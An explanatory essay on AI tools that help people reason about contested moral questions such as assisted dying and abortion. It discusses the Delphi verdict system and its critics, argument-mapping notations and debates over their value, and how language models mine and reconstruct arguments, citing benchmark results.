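# Using AI to help people reason about contested moral questions without imposing one ethical view

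## Moral disagreement and the ways an AI can respond to it

AI-assisted moral reasoning is the use of artificial intelligence to help people think through questions of right and wrong. Some tools give answers, while others help users reason toward their own. Most recent tools run on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The hardest questions for these tools are contested ones, such as abortion or assisted dying, on which informed and well-meaning people reach opposite conclusions.

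Suppose a woman's country is about to vote on whether doctors may help terminally ill patients die at their request. She leans in favour but is not confident, and she asks an AI whether assisted dying should be legal. The AI could give her a verdict, such as "yes, with safeguards". It could draw an argument map, a diagram of the claims on each side that shows which ones support or attack others. It could ask her questions, such as whether she would allow the same for a patient with decades to live, and what she would think of a request from someone who mainly feared being a burden. It could argue against her view as well as the best opponents of assisted dying do. Or, if she and her brother have been arguing about the vote, it could write a statement that both might sign, perhaps that nobody should ask to die for lack of good palliative care.

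These designs differ in what counts as success. A map can be complete and accurate without changing its reader's opinion, whereas a joint statement fails if one side refuses to sign it. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of aim "the goal problem" and finds that existing systems have settled it in different ways. Chatbots meant to reduce polarisation count a move towards the middle of an opinion scale as progress. Systems that look for common ground aim to produce a text the whole group endorses. Artificial moral advisers, AI systems meant to help a person make moral decisions, aim to improve that person's own reasoning. The designs also overlap. An adviser can derive a verdict from values the user has already stated, and a Socratic assistant, which asks questions and gives no verdict, comes close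 to arguing a case if all its questions push towards one conclusion.

### What people disagree about

In philosophy, an argument is a set of claims in which some, the premises, serve as reasons for another, the conclusion. One argument for legalising assisted dying has two premises: some dying patients suffer in ways that no treatment relieves, and a competent adult has the right to decide when her own suffering is no longer worth bearing. The conclusion is that the law should let a doctor help such a patient to die. The first premise describes how things are, while the second is normative, meaning that it is about what is good, right or owed. An argument about what the law ought to be needs at least one normative premise, because a description of the world does not by itself settle what anyone should do. In ordinary talk people often leave the normative premise out, which makes it easy to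 mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts.

Suppose the brother replies that a new law would lead old and disabled people to ask for death under pressure from their relatives. His sister doubts it. This is a disagreement about facts, and they could look at what has happened in places that already have such laws. But they might still disagree even if they agreed about the law's effects. Suppose both expect it to spare many patients a bad death, and to lead a few people to ask for and receive a death they would never otherwise have requested. She gives more weight to a patient's control over her own death, and he gives more weight to protecting those few. More data on the number of cases would make the tradeoff clearer but would not settle which of these matters more.

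A disagreement about whose evidence to trust is harder to see. The sister relies on official reports that doctors fill in. The brother thinks doctors who carry out the procedure are poor witnesses to coercion, and he trusts disability organisations, which she regards as campaigners. A new study will not end this dispute, because they will disagree about whether to trust whoever wrote it. An AI that summarises "the evidence" has the same difficulty, because it has to decide which sources to include.

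Most real disputes contain all of this at once, so it helps to look for the crux, meaning a claim whose resolution would change at least one side's conclusion. The brother's forecast about pressure is a crux if he would drop his opposition on learning that the pressure never came. If he also believes that intentional killing is always wrong, the forecast is not a crux, because his sister could refute it without changing his conclusion.

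Even a well-chosen crux does not resolve some disputes. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues adopt an account of "radical moral disagreements" with seven features. The parties hold incompatible views on a matter that needs a common policy; the dispute persists under good conditions for dialogue; it provokes strong emotions tied to people's sense of who they are; positions become more polarised; one or both sides try to silence the other; the dispute disrupts communities; and the parties disagree about evidence and expertise as well as values. They argue that such disputes typically have no principled middle ground, because coherent moral frameworks can support opposite positions. They draw on the philosopher Robert Fogelin, who argued in 1985 that two parties can lack the shared assumptions needed to make any progress.

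Assisted dying shows a limit to that claim. A legislature can restrict the law to patients with a short time to live, or require a waiting period, and people with incompatible values may accept the result as a compromise even though their values remain as far apart as before. The same paper also argues that whether a disagreement turns radical depends a good deal on its social setting, so the same conflict of values can go well in one conversation and badly in another. An AI tool could therefore help people disagree more constructively even where it cannot bring them to agree.

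### Why someone might want help without a verdict

A computer asked for a ship's position should simply give it, but there is a case for answering a question about assisted dying with thoughtful questions, partly because disagreement on the subject persists. People who know the same facts and reason with care still reach opposite conclusions, which is some evidence that a confident answer from any one source claims too much. There is also no agreed method for showing which side is mistaken. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), who built a system that did give moral verdicts, wrote in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that society had reached no consensus on the general principles of morality. They also noted that philosophers have long disputed whether moral truths hold independently of human needs and cultures, and they expected no resolution soon.

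Disagreement alone does not make every answer equally good. A further reason for withholding the verdict concerns the person who receives it. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of moral testimony, which means believing a moral claim because someone else has asserted it. People readily believe a stranger about the time of a train, but relying on someone else's word seems more questionable when the claim is moral. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and comes to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

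Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. Hills describes this as the abilities to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give that explanation in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Someone without these abilities cannot justify herself to other people. She may also do the right thing without doing it for the reasons that make it right. The same applies to the woman with the vote. A reply of "yes, with safeguards" does not equip her to say which safeguards, or whether the law should cover a patient with dementia who made the request years earlier, which her brother may well ask next. Hills does not object to taking advice, so long as the person weighs it alongside other considerations.

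David Enoch, however, defends deferring to others on moral questions in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), because it can reduce the risk of wronging someone. He imagines a friend whose judgements about whether their country's wars are justified have repeatedly turned out better than his own. If he still acts on his own judgement, he exposes other people to a higher risk of being wronged so that he can think for himself. Enoch can grant that understanding is valuable while denying that it justifies this added risk.

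The two positions are closer than they look, since much depends on whether the person can tell who is reliable. Enoch's friend earned his trust over several wars, because Enoch came to share the friend's view after them. It is hard to see how an AI could build a similar record on assisted dying, because anyone checking its past answers would first have to settle the questions that divide people. How much time the person has also matters. A voter with a month to think loses little by working through the arguments, but a daughter at a bedside who must answer a doctor tonight may reasonably want someone to tell her what to do. A verdict given with reasons can also help the user begin to understand the question, provided they read the reasons. The case for withholding verdicts is therefore strongest for public questions that people have time to think about, and it weakens as the decision becomes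 more urgent.

### Delphi, a system that gave verdicts

In autumn 2021, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) put a system named Delphi on a public website. Visitors typed in a situation and received a short moral judgement. AI2 (2021) described Delphi as a first step toward machine morality and reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks.

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, who are paid small sums online for short tasks. The collection, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, drew on existing datasets. About 1.45 million of its entries come from a dataset of rules of thumb that crowdworkers had written about everyday situations taken from two Reddit forums, a newspaper advice column and a set of short stories. Smaller sources contributed stories about people who kept or broke a norm, and judgements on offensive posts. Another source, the ETHICS benchmark,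 consisted of clear-cut cases because its compilers had deliberately left out divisive ones such as "mercy killing" and capital punishment. Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), learned to predict a label for any situation (good, bad, or a matter of personal discretion) and a few words such as "it's rude".

Delphi worked well on everyday cases. For "killing a bear" it returned "it's wrong", for killing one to save a child "it's okay", and for killing one to please a child "it's wrong" again. On examples outside its training data, its output matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. Part of the gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that GPT-3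 reached 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, and that the later GPT-4 reached 79.5% without any. They also described the crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American. The 92.8% therefore measures how well Delphi predicted what those people would say, mostly about matters on which they had little reason to disagree.

Visitors to the website also asked about other matters. When asked whether the user should have an abortion, the first version of Delphi replied "you should". Others found that small changes of wording could reverse a judgement. Delphi called genocide wrong but answered "okay" to genocide "if it creates jobs". It approved of practising the drums at 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful,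 and that users easily drew racist and sexist pronouncements from the site. Within days AI2 added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it added terms that visitors had to accept before asking anything.

Better engineering might fix errors of this kind, but in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the project itself. Delphi's developers had presented it as descriptive, a record of what people happen to think. Talat and colleagues argued that a system that answers a new question with "it's wrong" is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend. They also objected to averaging people's judgements. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, the average guess of an ox's weight was close to the actual weight, which a scale could confirm. Moral answers can't be checked that way, and a majority can be wrong. The critics pointed to hostility towards Roma people,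 which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. Societies have corrected such views through dissent and debate, as they did over slavery, but a model that turns present opinion into verdicts gives dissenters nobody to argue with. The critics called this "populism without democracy". Nobody could be held accountable for the verdicts either, since the crowdworkers had no control over how the model used their judgements.

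In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that they had started from people's judgements because no moral principles are generally agreed on and scientists should not impose their own. They based their approach on a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which collects many people's judgements on many cases and looks for shared patterns. They compared Delphi with the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions country by country without endorsing them. They rejected the charge that conflicting judgements cannot yield a consistent ethics, arguing that moral philosophers always begin from conflicting intuitions and adjust principles and judgements until they fit together, a method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They conceded that Delphi had absorbed prejudices from its data. In a test that paired 38 human rights with 213 social groups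 ("poor people have the right to own property"), it failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases. After further training on questions from the public website, the figure fell to 0.68%.

The reply about conflicting intuitions is sound as far as it goes, though its authors admit that Delphi does not reconcile them. The comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey on abortion would show how many people hold each view, so a reader would see that the country is split. Delphi's single answer hid this split, which is among the most useful things a user could learn about a contested question. Its developers nearly conceded this when they listed, among the open problems, how a system might deal with controversial issues and whether it could report a spread of moral opinions instead of a single one.

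The two camps hardly differed on the use of Delphi as an adviser. Its developers wrote that it should not be a source of ethical advice for humans. Jiang and colleagues repeated in 2025 that it was not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions, but left open whether a better successor might one day do so. Talat and colleagues preferred a different approach, in which machine learning assists people who still make the decisions themselves.

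## How an argument map sets out a moral disagreement

The sister and brother who disagree about assisted dying could start by mapping their arguments, with each claim in a box, or node, and arrows showing which claims support or attack others. The method is much older than the software most people now use for it. In a logic textbook first published in 1826, Richard Whately suggested that students draw arguments as trees.

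### A map of assisted dying, step by step

A map starts from its root claim, the conclusion that all the other claims bear on. The sister writes, "The law should let doctors help terminally ill adults to die at their request." The root claim has to be a full statement, because nobody can support or attack a bare topic such as "assisted dying". She puts her first reason below it: "Some terminally ill adults suffer in ways that no treatment relieves."

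The reason in this argument only describes patients, while the conclusion is about what the law should do, yet many listeners would accept the argument as complete. Reasoning Lab, which publishes tutorials on argument mapping, calls a premise that the speaker leaves out a hidden premise, and holds that most everyday arguments have one. Its *Rabbit Rule* gives a simple way to find hidden premises. The rule is that nothing may appear in the conclusion that is not already in a premise, just as a conjuror can only pull out a rabbit that someone has put in the hat. The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) apply the rule to an argument for banning school uniforms because they are expensive. The stated reason doesn't mention a ban, so the argument needs a further premise, that we should ban expensive things, which looks doubtful once it is written down.

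In the sister's argument, "the law should let doctors help" appears in the conclusion but not in the premise, so she adds a normative premise: "If no treatment relieves an adult's suffering, the law should let a doctor help her to die at her request." Under a second check, from Reasoning Lab's *Holding Hands*, anything that appears in one premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise. The argument passes because both premises now mention suffering that no treatment relieves. Neither premise supports the conclusion without the other, so the map joins them under a single arrow.

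Writing the premise out also shows which patients it covers. It doesn't mention terminal illness, so it would cover a patient in untreatable pain with decades to live. If the sister does not want that, she has to restrict the premise to the dying and explain why the restriction matters. Her argument also supports less than she thought. It covers only patients whose suffering no treatment relieves, but her root claim covers all terminally ill adults. She can find another reason for including the rest, or change the root claim to "some terminally ill adults". Suppose she changes the root claim.

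Campaigners' arguments have similar gaps. ProCon's *Should euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide be legal?* quotes Michael Irwin, a doctor who argued that people at the end of life should have a choice about what happens to them, whether they are terminally ill or simply old. He then asked for a law covering people with a severe condition that causes unbearable symptoms. His principle also applies to people without such a condition, so an opponent could fairly ask why the law should exclude them.

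The rules don't say which premise to add when several would fill the gap. According to *The Problem of Missing Premises*, how to judge what a missing premise is remains an open question. A hostile mapper could have given the sister the premise that the law should allow anything that ends suffering, which is easy to refute. *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012), a set of argument maps that began as a study for a German ministry, follows the principle of charity, which means making each argument as strong as possible. An AI that fills in hidden premises needs a rule of this kind, because it could otherwise make one side look foolish without openly criticizing it.

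The brother might reply by attacking the first premise, saying that good palliative care relieves almost all suffering at the end of life. But some patients could still suffer in ways that no treatment relieves, so this isn't yet an objection to the premise. For Betz and Cacean, one argument attacks another only if its conclusion negates one of the other's premises. The brother needs the stronger claim that palliative care can relieve every dying patient, which is harder to defend. He can also attack the normative premise by arguing that intentionally killing a patient is always wrong.

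Another kind of objection accepts both premises but denies that they are enough. The brother might grant that unrelievable suffering is a good reason for a law, but still oppose one because it would lead some old or disabled people to ask for death under pressure. He would be objecting to the inference from the premises to the conclusion, so the arrow for his objection points at another arrow instead of a box. Argdown is a text notation that software uses to draw maps. *Elements of an argument map*, part of its guide, calls this kind of objection an undercut and colours it purple, with support in green and attacks in red.

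The brother can object in this way only if his sister's normative premise allows exceptions. If it allows none, the conclusion follows, and he must deny a premise to reject it. Betz and Cacean point out that arguments which treat one consequence as decisive rely on a further premise, that no opposing moral reasons outweigh it. The objection about pressure then counts against that premise. Their approach needs more boxes, but it shows that the sister's argument depended on weighing one consideration against another.

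With the undercut kept as an undercut, the map looks like this:

| Node | Claim | Place on the map | Fact or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The law should let doctors help some terminally ill adults to die at their request. | Conclusion | Value |
| 1 | Some terminally ill adults suffer in ways that no treatment relieves. | Supports the root, together with 2 | Fact |
| 2 | If no treatment relieves an adult's suffering, the law should let a doctor help her to die at her request. | Supports the root, together with 1 | Value |
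| 3 | Good palliative care can relieve every dying patient's suffering. | Attacks 1 | Fact |
| 4 | Killing a patient intentionally is always wrong. | Attacks 2 | Value |
| 5 | Such a law would lead some old or disabled people to ask for death under pressure. | Attacks the inference, together with 6 | Fact |
| 6 | The law should not expose people to this pressure, even to spare others a bad death. | Attacks the inference, together with 5 | Value |

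### Separating factual cruxes from value cruxes

The last column helps people avoid mistaking disagreements about values for disagreements about facts. *Assisted dying*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school, sorts the public debate in the same way. It treats the right to determine how one dies as something to discuss with friends and family, and pressure on older people as a question of fact.

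A single sentence often contains both a factual claim and a moral one. City AM's *The Debate* sets Paul Blomfield, who chairs the campaign group Dignity in Dying, against an opponent of a new law he supports. Blomfield says that laws written for terminally ill people have nowhere expanded beyond them, which anyone can check against the legal record. The opponent replies that most people who end their lives under Oregon's law cite the fear of being a burden. That is also a factual claim, but it counts against the law only if combined with a view about what such a fear means. One reader will take it as a sign of pressure, while another will say that a dying woman may reasonably care about how her illness affects her family, and that it is for her to decide how much this counts. The sister and brother could agree on the Oregon figures and still disagree about node 5, because they mean different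 things by "pressure". They would need to divide the node into a claim about what patients report and a claim about which motives make a choice unfree. Courts face the same difficulty. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that individual autonomy is the overriding concern, and Debating Matters' *Assisted dying should be legalised* reports several cases since then in which people disputed whether the patient had chosen freely.

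To find a crux on the map, a person can suppose that one node is false and see whether their conclusion still has support. Removing node 5, for example, leaves an opponent's conclusion unsupported only if they do not also accept node 4. Cruxes therefore differ from person to person, and the map can show someone's cruxes only after they have marked which claims they accept. Software can also use those marks to calculate what a person's beliefs commit them to.

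### Three notations

The map above uses premise and conclusion notation. In the version that Davies, Barnett and van Gelder teach, the main conclusion goes at the top, a green shaded area below it marks each reason, and every premise has its own white box inside that area. They argue that the format makes bad reasoning easier to spot, since a badly constructed map has visible gaps, whereas dense prose can seem rigorous even when the reasoning is bad. Mapping arguments this way takes a lot of work, and Betz and Cacean set out only a few in full and sketched the rest in a sentence or two.

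A pro and con tree is quicker to make. On Kialo, a debate website, users place each claim under another as a pro or a con, and they can rate how much it affects the claim above. Kialo Edu's *Should euthanasia be legalized?* uses such a tree in lessons for pupils aged 15 to 18, who work in two teams and then hold a debate. Anyone can read the tree without training, but it has no separate place for a hidden premise. The sister's point about suffering would appear as a single pro. A reader who accepts that patients suffer but denies that the law should therefore let doctors help them die could only add a con beneath it, which would look like a denial of the suffering.

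IBIS (issue-based information system), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel developed around 1970, starts from a question instead of a claim. Its maps contain questions, called issues, along with positions that answer them and arguments for or against each position. The sister and brother might begin with "How should the law treat a dying patient who asks for help to die?" The positions could include a complete ban, a ban that prosecutors do not enforce, a law limited to the last months of life, and a legal right to palliative care. An objection can lead to a new question with its own answers, as when the worry about pressure becomes "How could doctors detect it?" This suits people who have not yet decided what the options are, and it avoids forcing them into two camps. However, the arguments are usually as rough as those on a pro and con tree, so normative premises are just as easy to miss.

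These notations can also be combined. Argdown lets a writer start with a nested list of pros and cons and later expand any argument on it into premises and a conclusion. On a moral question, expanding an argument is most useful when two people keep repeating the same pro and con to each other, since the repetition often means they disagree about something neither has written down.

### Maps of real controversies

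Betz and Cacean mapped the ethical debate over climate engineering, which is large-scale technical intervention to offset climate change, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research commissioned the study. They drew the maps from texts in a bibliography that Cacean compiled, and revised them after presenting them at a symposium and a workshop in 2010. The maps contain over 100 numbered arguments, with an overview and a separate map for each part of the debate. The debate covers more than a dozen technologies, and an argument that is convincing about one may be weak about another. The maps therefore refer to "technology T", and readers have to substitute a real one, such as fertilising the ocean with iron, before they judge whether a premise is true.

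The central argument for research works only if three claims are true: T should be ready for use in future, the side-effects of research are negligible by comparison, and only immediate research would make T ready in time. Betz and Cacean found that people had hardly discussed the third claim. A reader of the individual papers could easily have missed this, because each paper covers only the points that interest its author.

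The study also separates facts from values on a larger scale. Its arguments from fairness combine the prediction that the technology would affect regions differently with the normative premise that such differences are unjust. Betz and Cacean divided the arguments into those with normative premises they thought unlikely to win consensus and those that combine widely shared principles with disputed facts or applications. They put the religious arguments in the first class and most warnings about risk in the second, and admitted that the classification was partly subjective. The rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad appeared in arguments both for and against the technology, so two people who agree to be cautious may still disagree about climate engineering.

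Betz and Cacean describe their maps as neutral because the maps contain only if-then claims. Anyone who accepts certain premises must accept the conclusion, but the map doesn't show whether the premises are true, so a claim with ten supporting arguments may still be false. Betz and Cacean also accept that no reconstruction is the only correct one, although they think that once the arguments are on the map, whether a position is self-consistent is an objective matter. The mapper still has real influence, since they have to choose the texts and the wording before any if-then claim exists.

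Other mappers have recorded what people said in a discussion. The Centre for Argument Technology's *The Morality of Abortion* covers two episodes of *The Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme about ethical disputes, from February 2012 and October 2017. Human analysts identified the claims and the links between them, and software then calculated several measures from the map. An issue is "central" if it connects to many other central issues. This is calculated in a similar way to Google's ranking of web pages. An issue is "divisive" if it attracts many arguments on both sides. "Cogency" is the proportion of claims that have support, and the Centre considers a higher proportion better.

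Divisiveness helps identify possible cruxes, though people may argue most about a claim that wouldn't change anyone's conclusion. Cogency suits moral debate less well. It measures whether speakers give reasons, regardless of how good those reasons are, and chains of moral reasons have to stop somewhere. The score falls if a speaker says that a foetus has a right to life and gives no reason because they regard the claim as basic, but adding even a poor reason would raise it. The maps also took a lot of work to make. In an article for The Conversation, the team behind them wrote that each debate produced thousands of utterances and thousands more connections, and that highly trained analysts needed hours to work through a few minutes of talk.

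The Society Library, an American non-profit, has worked on a larger scale. The You Are Not So Smart podcast episode *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024) describes its aim as turning public arguments into something that one person or a committee can understand and use. Its best-known map covers Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear power plant. The Society Library's president, Jamie Joyce, says in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that it contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 references, which included seismic safety hearings, government archives and activists' TikTok videos. The map took about 8,000 hours of research, or roughly 80 minutes per entry, and is too large to display in full on a screen. Joyce calls it messy and unfinished, because work stopped when the grant ran out. The dispute continued,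 and KQED's *The View Inside California's Last Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) reports that the question of extending the plant's life was returning to the state capital.

### Are such maps worth making?

Joyce was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who explained in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (May 2026) why he always refuses grants to projects that promise to improve debate by mapping it. She had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite her reply in Alexander's style, so the arguments are hers but much of the phrasing may not be.

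Alexander's main complaint is that real arguments are matters of degree. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if it is true, nothing follows until someone estimates how large the harm was, compares it with the benefits of a particular lockdown, and adopts some theory of what is good. Someone else may then object that lockdowns violate civil rights regardless of their harms and benefits. A few circles joined by arrows leave all this out, and he thinks they encourage people to attack one link and claim to have won the argument. Joyce answers that each of these questions belongs on the map as a node with its own evidence and objections. She adds that the Society Library uses more than 20 relations between nodes, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable", so its maps need not present every argument as a proof.

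This answers the charge that maps must be crude, but not the point about degree. A node such as "the benefits outweigh the harms" shows where someone has to weigh them, but the map doesn't do the weighing. Betz and Cacean found the same problem in their own map. How to weigh side-effects was an issue throughout the controversy, and which arguments a person accepted depended on the answer, but the participants did not address it explicitly. In the assisted dying map, the equivalent question is how many deaths under pressure would be too many. Joyce suggests attaching probabilities to the nodes, which would help with uncertain forecasts, but someone would still have to supply the moral weights.

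Alexander also argues that disputes rarely depend on a false fact or a fallacy. People who turn out to have their facts wrong usually switch to other arguments. He describes a panel on why people disagree about the dangers of AI. Its best explanation, which involved no mistake on either side, was that some people gave a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for sudden progress, while others distrusted such arguments and expected change to be slow, as it usually is. Joyce concedes nearly all of this, including that the crux is usually how to weigh different kinds of evidence and that a map cannot change the mind of someone unwilling to change it.

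The concession matters little for a tool meant to help people understand their disagreement. Alexander's panel found a crux, and the participants presumably understood one another better as a result. His objection works against tools that are supposed to show which side is wrong. It leaves open whether a map is a better way to find the crux than an hour's conversation like the one in his example.

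Alexander thinks small maps mislead, but that adding enough circles to make them accurate makes them too complicated to help anyone except perhaps people with poor working memory. Joyce replies that this describes everyone, since nobody can hold a thousand linked claims in mind, which is why people write things down. She is right about memory, but writing only helps if the reader can find the relevant part. The Society Library turns its research into a "decision-making model" for a council member who has to vote the next day, and it offers reports to others. These readers depend on whoever decided what to include, as readers of any briefing do. If they have time, they can check that choice against the full map, which is an advantage over an ordinary briefing.

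Alexander's last main objection is that hardly anyone wants these tools. He says people online enjoy attacking their opponents but don't want the argument that follows, and an app for arguing needs two willing people at the same time. Joyce agrees about the people who are quarrelling but says her readers are everyone else, such as mediators, policy analysts, students and undecided citizens. She cites a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, more than 30 university students who learned the method, and the policy team at OpenAI. She answers Alexander's claim of two thousand years without a success by pointing to Plato's dialogues and to Thomas Aquinas, who set out theology as objections and replies.

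Joyce's best answer is the change of audience, which fits the woman with a vote, who doesn't need to find an opponent online. The evidence of demand is weaker. It is the Society Library's own account, and Joyce says that clients can have the results in any format, which suggests that some of them want the research more than the map. She also writes that people will use such methods only "when forced", as students are. Plato and Aquinas wrote prose, so their work shows that carefully ordered argument is worth reading, but not that diagrams are. Alexander's doubt about whether many people will choose to read maps therefore still stands, as does his point about degree. But a language model might change the cost of making maps, which Joyce's figures show is high.

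### Testimony, stories and feeling

A further objection is that maps favour people who argue explicitly. People often discuss assisted dying by describing a parent's last weeks, and the mapper has to reduce the story to a claim. "I watched my mother beg for it to end" becomes "some patients suffer in ways that no treatment relieves", which loses most of what made the listener take the fact seriously. Someone who has never seen a bad death may accept the claim and still misjudge how much it should count, and the map leaves that judgement to the reader. People who are good at stating premises also find their views on the map more easily than people who speak from experience.

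A map can treat testimony as evidence and show what it depends on. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) discusses an argument that rests on the word of an author called John Doe. Natural replies include "who is John Doe?" and "he only wants funding for his research". These make sense as attacks on the hidden premise that Doe's word is a good reason to believe the claim, not as denials that he said it. Adding a similar premise would help the sister and brother with their dispute about doctors' reports and disability organisations, since each could say what makes a source trustworthy. It would also separate the claim that something happened to someone from the claim that it happens often, which a moving story can lead people to confuse.

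Stories can also supply reasons that the map lacks. Esther Rantzen, a British broadcaster with cancer, announced that she had joined Dignitas, a Swiss organisation that offers assisted suicide. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, she wanted the option if her suffering became unbearable. The sister's map covers patients who are already suffering. It should also have a node for people who may never use the law but would live their remaining months with less fear because it exists.

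The map still loses the feeling in a person's account. The best remedy is to attach the original account to the node, as a recording or in the speaker's own words, so that a reader can read or hear it before deciding how much it matters. The Society Library already collects some of this material. According to Deep Tech Week's *The Society Library*, the Library extracts sentiments as well as arguments and evidence, and its sources include interviews.

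## How language models build argument maps

Argument mining automatically extracts claims from text and identifies which ones support or attack each other. It could provide argument maps for people who would never draw one themselves. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of tools for online deliberation, describes a 2010 study in which users needed a lot of help from moderators to fit their ideas into an argument map, and had their ordinary conversations elsewhere. With a language model, people can write as they normally would and let the software build the map.

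### One paragraph, six steps

Suppose a widower writes this to a public consultation on assisted dying:

> My wife died in pain that no drug could relieve. Nobody should have to die like that, so the law should let doctors help. Opponents say old people would be pressured into it. But two doctors would have to approve every request.

The software first splits the text into five claims. Two of them are in the second sentence, which contains both a moral premise ("nobody should have to die like that") and the conclusion. A program that treats each sentence as one claim would put both in the same box, so an opponent who accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion couldn't object to the conclusion alone.

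Next, the model labels each claim. "The law should let doctors help" is the conclusion, and most of the rest are premises, but the widower attributes the claim about pressure to his opponents. A model that misses the words "opponents say" would record that claim as his own view.

The model then links the claims by classifying whether two claims belong to the same argument and, if so, whether one supports or attacks the other. The claim about two doctors answers the worry about pressure, so it attacks an objection and indirectly supports the conclusion. A model might mistake it for an objection to the law because the sentence starts with "but".

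The model then adds premises he left out. Approval by two doctors only addresses the worry about pressure if they would usually notice it, which he does not say. If the model writes that two doctors would always notice it, anyone can refute him with a single case they missed.

Once many people contribute, the software also has to merge duplicates. Suppose someone else writes that old people would ask to die because they felt they were a burden. A model could easily merge this with the claim about pressure, and the widower's reply would then seem to deal with both worries. But two doctors might detect a bullying relative and still have no answer to a patient who has privately concluded that she is a burden.

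Finally, the software links each box to the sentence it came from and to any outside evidence. That evidence may be about the same subject as the claim without supporting it. A survey of how many hospice patients report pain does not show that drugs could not have relieved it, but a reader who sees the survey cited beside the widower's first claim will probably assume it supports that claim.

### What models do well and badly

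*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel et al., 2026) tested eleven language models on most of these steps and on related skills, using 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. For most tasks, it reports an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4.1 did best overall. With a few worked examples in its prompt, it averaged 0.60 on mining tasks and 0.66 on perspective tasks, such as identifying which side an argument takes. It scored lower on reasoning tasks (0.56), such as spotting fallacies, and on judging an argument's quality (0.48).

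Scores on individual tasks varied widely around the averages. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.91 at picking the right unstated premise from two candidates, although choosing between two written premises is easier than writing one. Models did much worse at splitting a text into claims. On one collection of web texts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.21, partly because the test counted a claim only if the model marked exactly the same words as the human annotators. GPT-4.1 scored 0.44 at judging how similar two arguments are, which merging depends on. Mistral 22B, a much smaller model, reached 0.64 after training on that task.

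Some of the errors were systematic. When asked whether the first of two arguments was better or worse than the second, Mistral 22B answered "better" for 89% of 3,000 pairs, and for 93% when the prompt included examples. Llama 3.3 70B's share of "better" answers rose from 49% to 76% with examples. If a tool used such a model to keep only the stronger arguments, the arguments it kept would depend partly on their order.

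Models also had trouble with emotional language, but here the answer key is open to doubt. One argument was a rhetorical question: how could torturing babies for fun ever be right or wrong unless the universe contains objective rights and wrongs? The annotators labelled it an appeal to emotion, and Llama 3.3 70B was marked wrong for calling it a false dilemma. The argument does offer only two options, so a philosophy teacher might well agree with the model.

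GPT-4.1 was about a year old when *ArgBench* appeared in April 2026. Newer models probably do better on these tasks, but how much better is unclear.

### GAAR and the faithful reconstruction

When a language model maps an argument, it adds the most material of its own when filling in unstated premises. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine that does this, called GAAR (generalized automatic argument reconstruction), which turns a passage into a list of premises and a conclusion. The paper's worked example is a passage arguing that we should allow abortion, on the grounds that we allow contraception, that abortion likewise prevents a potential human being from developing, and that the morning-after pill makes the comparison closer still.

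GAAR first checks for fallacies, because the reconstruction of a fallacious argument should preserve the fallacy. In this case it detects a "false equivalence". A language model then writes out the premises, including two that the passage leaves unstated. One is that preventing a potential human being from developing is the morally relevant property. The other is that if two practices share this property and we allow one, we should also allow the other.

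The model next translates every line into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "everything that has property P also has property M". A SAT solver, an ordinary logic program rather than a language model, checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If it doesn't, the model has to write a new reconstruction. If it does, the solver deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses, and the model translates the formulas back into English.

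The last stage tests whether the result is faithful, meaning that it keeps the content and intent of the original. A language model acts as judge and applies three criteria:

- accuracy: the premises and conclusion do not misstate the argument;
- completeness: no premise that the argument needs is missing;
- parsimony: no premise is superfluous.

The first attempt at the abortion argument fails on accuracy for two reasons. The added premises are general enough to cover celibacy too, which the writer did not have in mind. The formulas also use one symbol for both "we allow" and "we should allow", so the conclusion describes what society does instead of what it ought to do. The second attempt, which uses a separate symbol for each phrase and limits the added premises to contraception and abortion, passes.

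This check caught a real confusion of fact and value. But in the version that passed, the last premise is effectively that if abortion resembles contraception in this respect, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. An opponent can reject that premise but can't test it on other cases, which is how people often discover whether they believe a moral principle. This version also omits the morning-after pill, because the proof didn't require it. The writer had mentioned the pill to show that the resemblance comes in degrees, which the formulas can't express.

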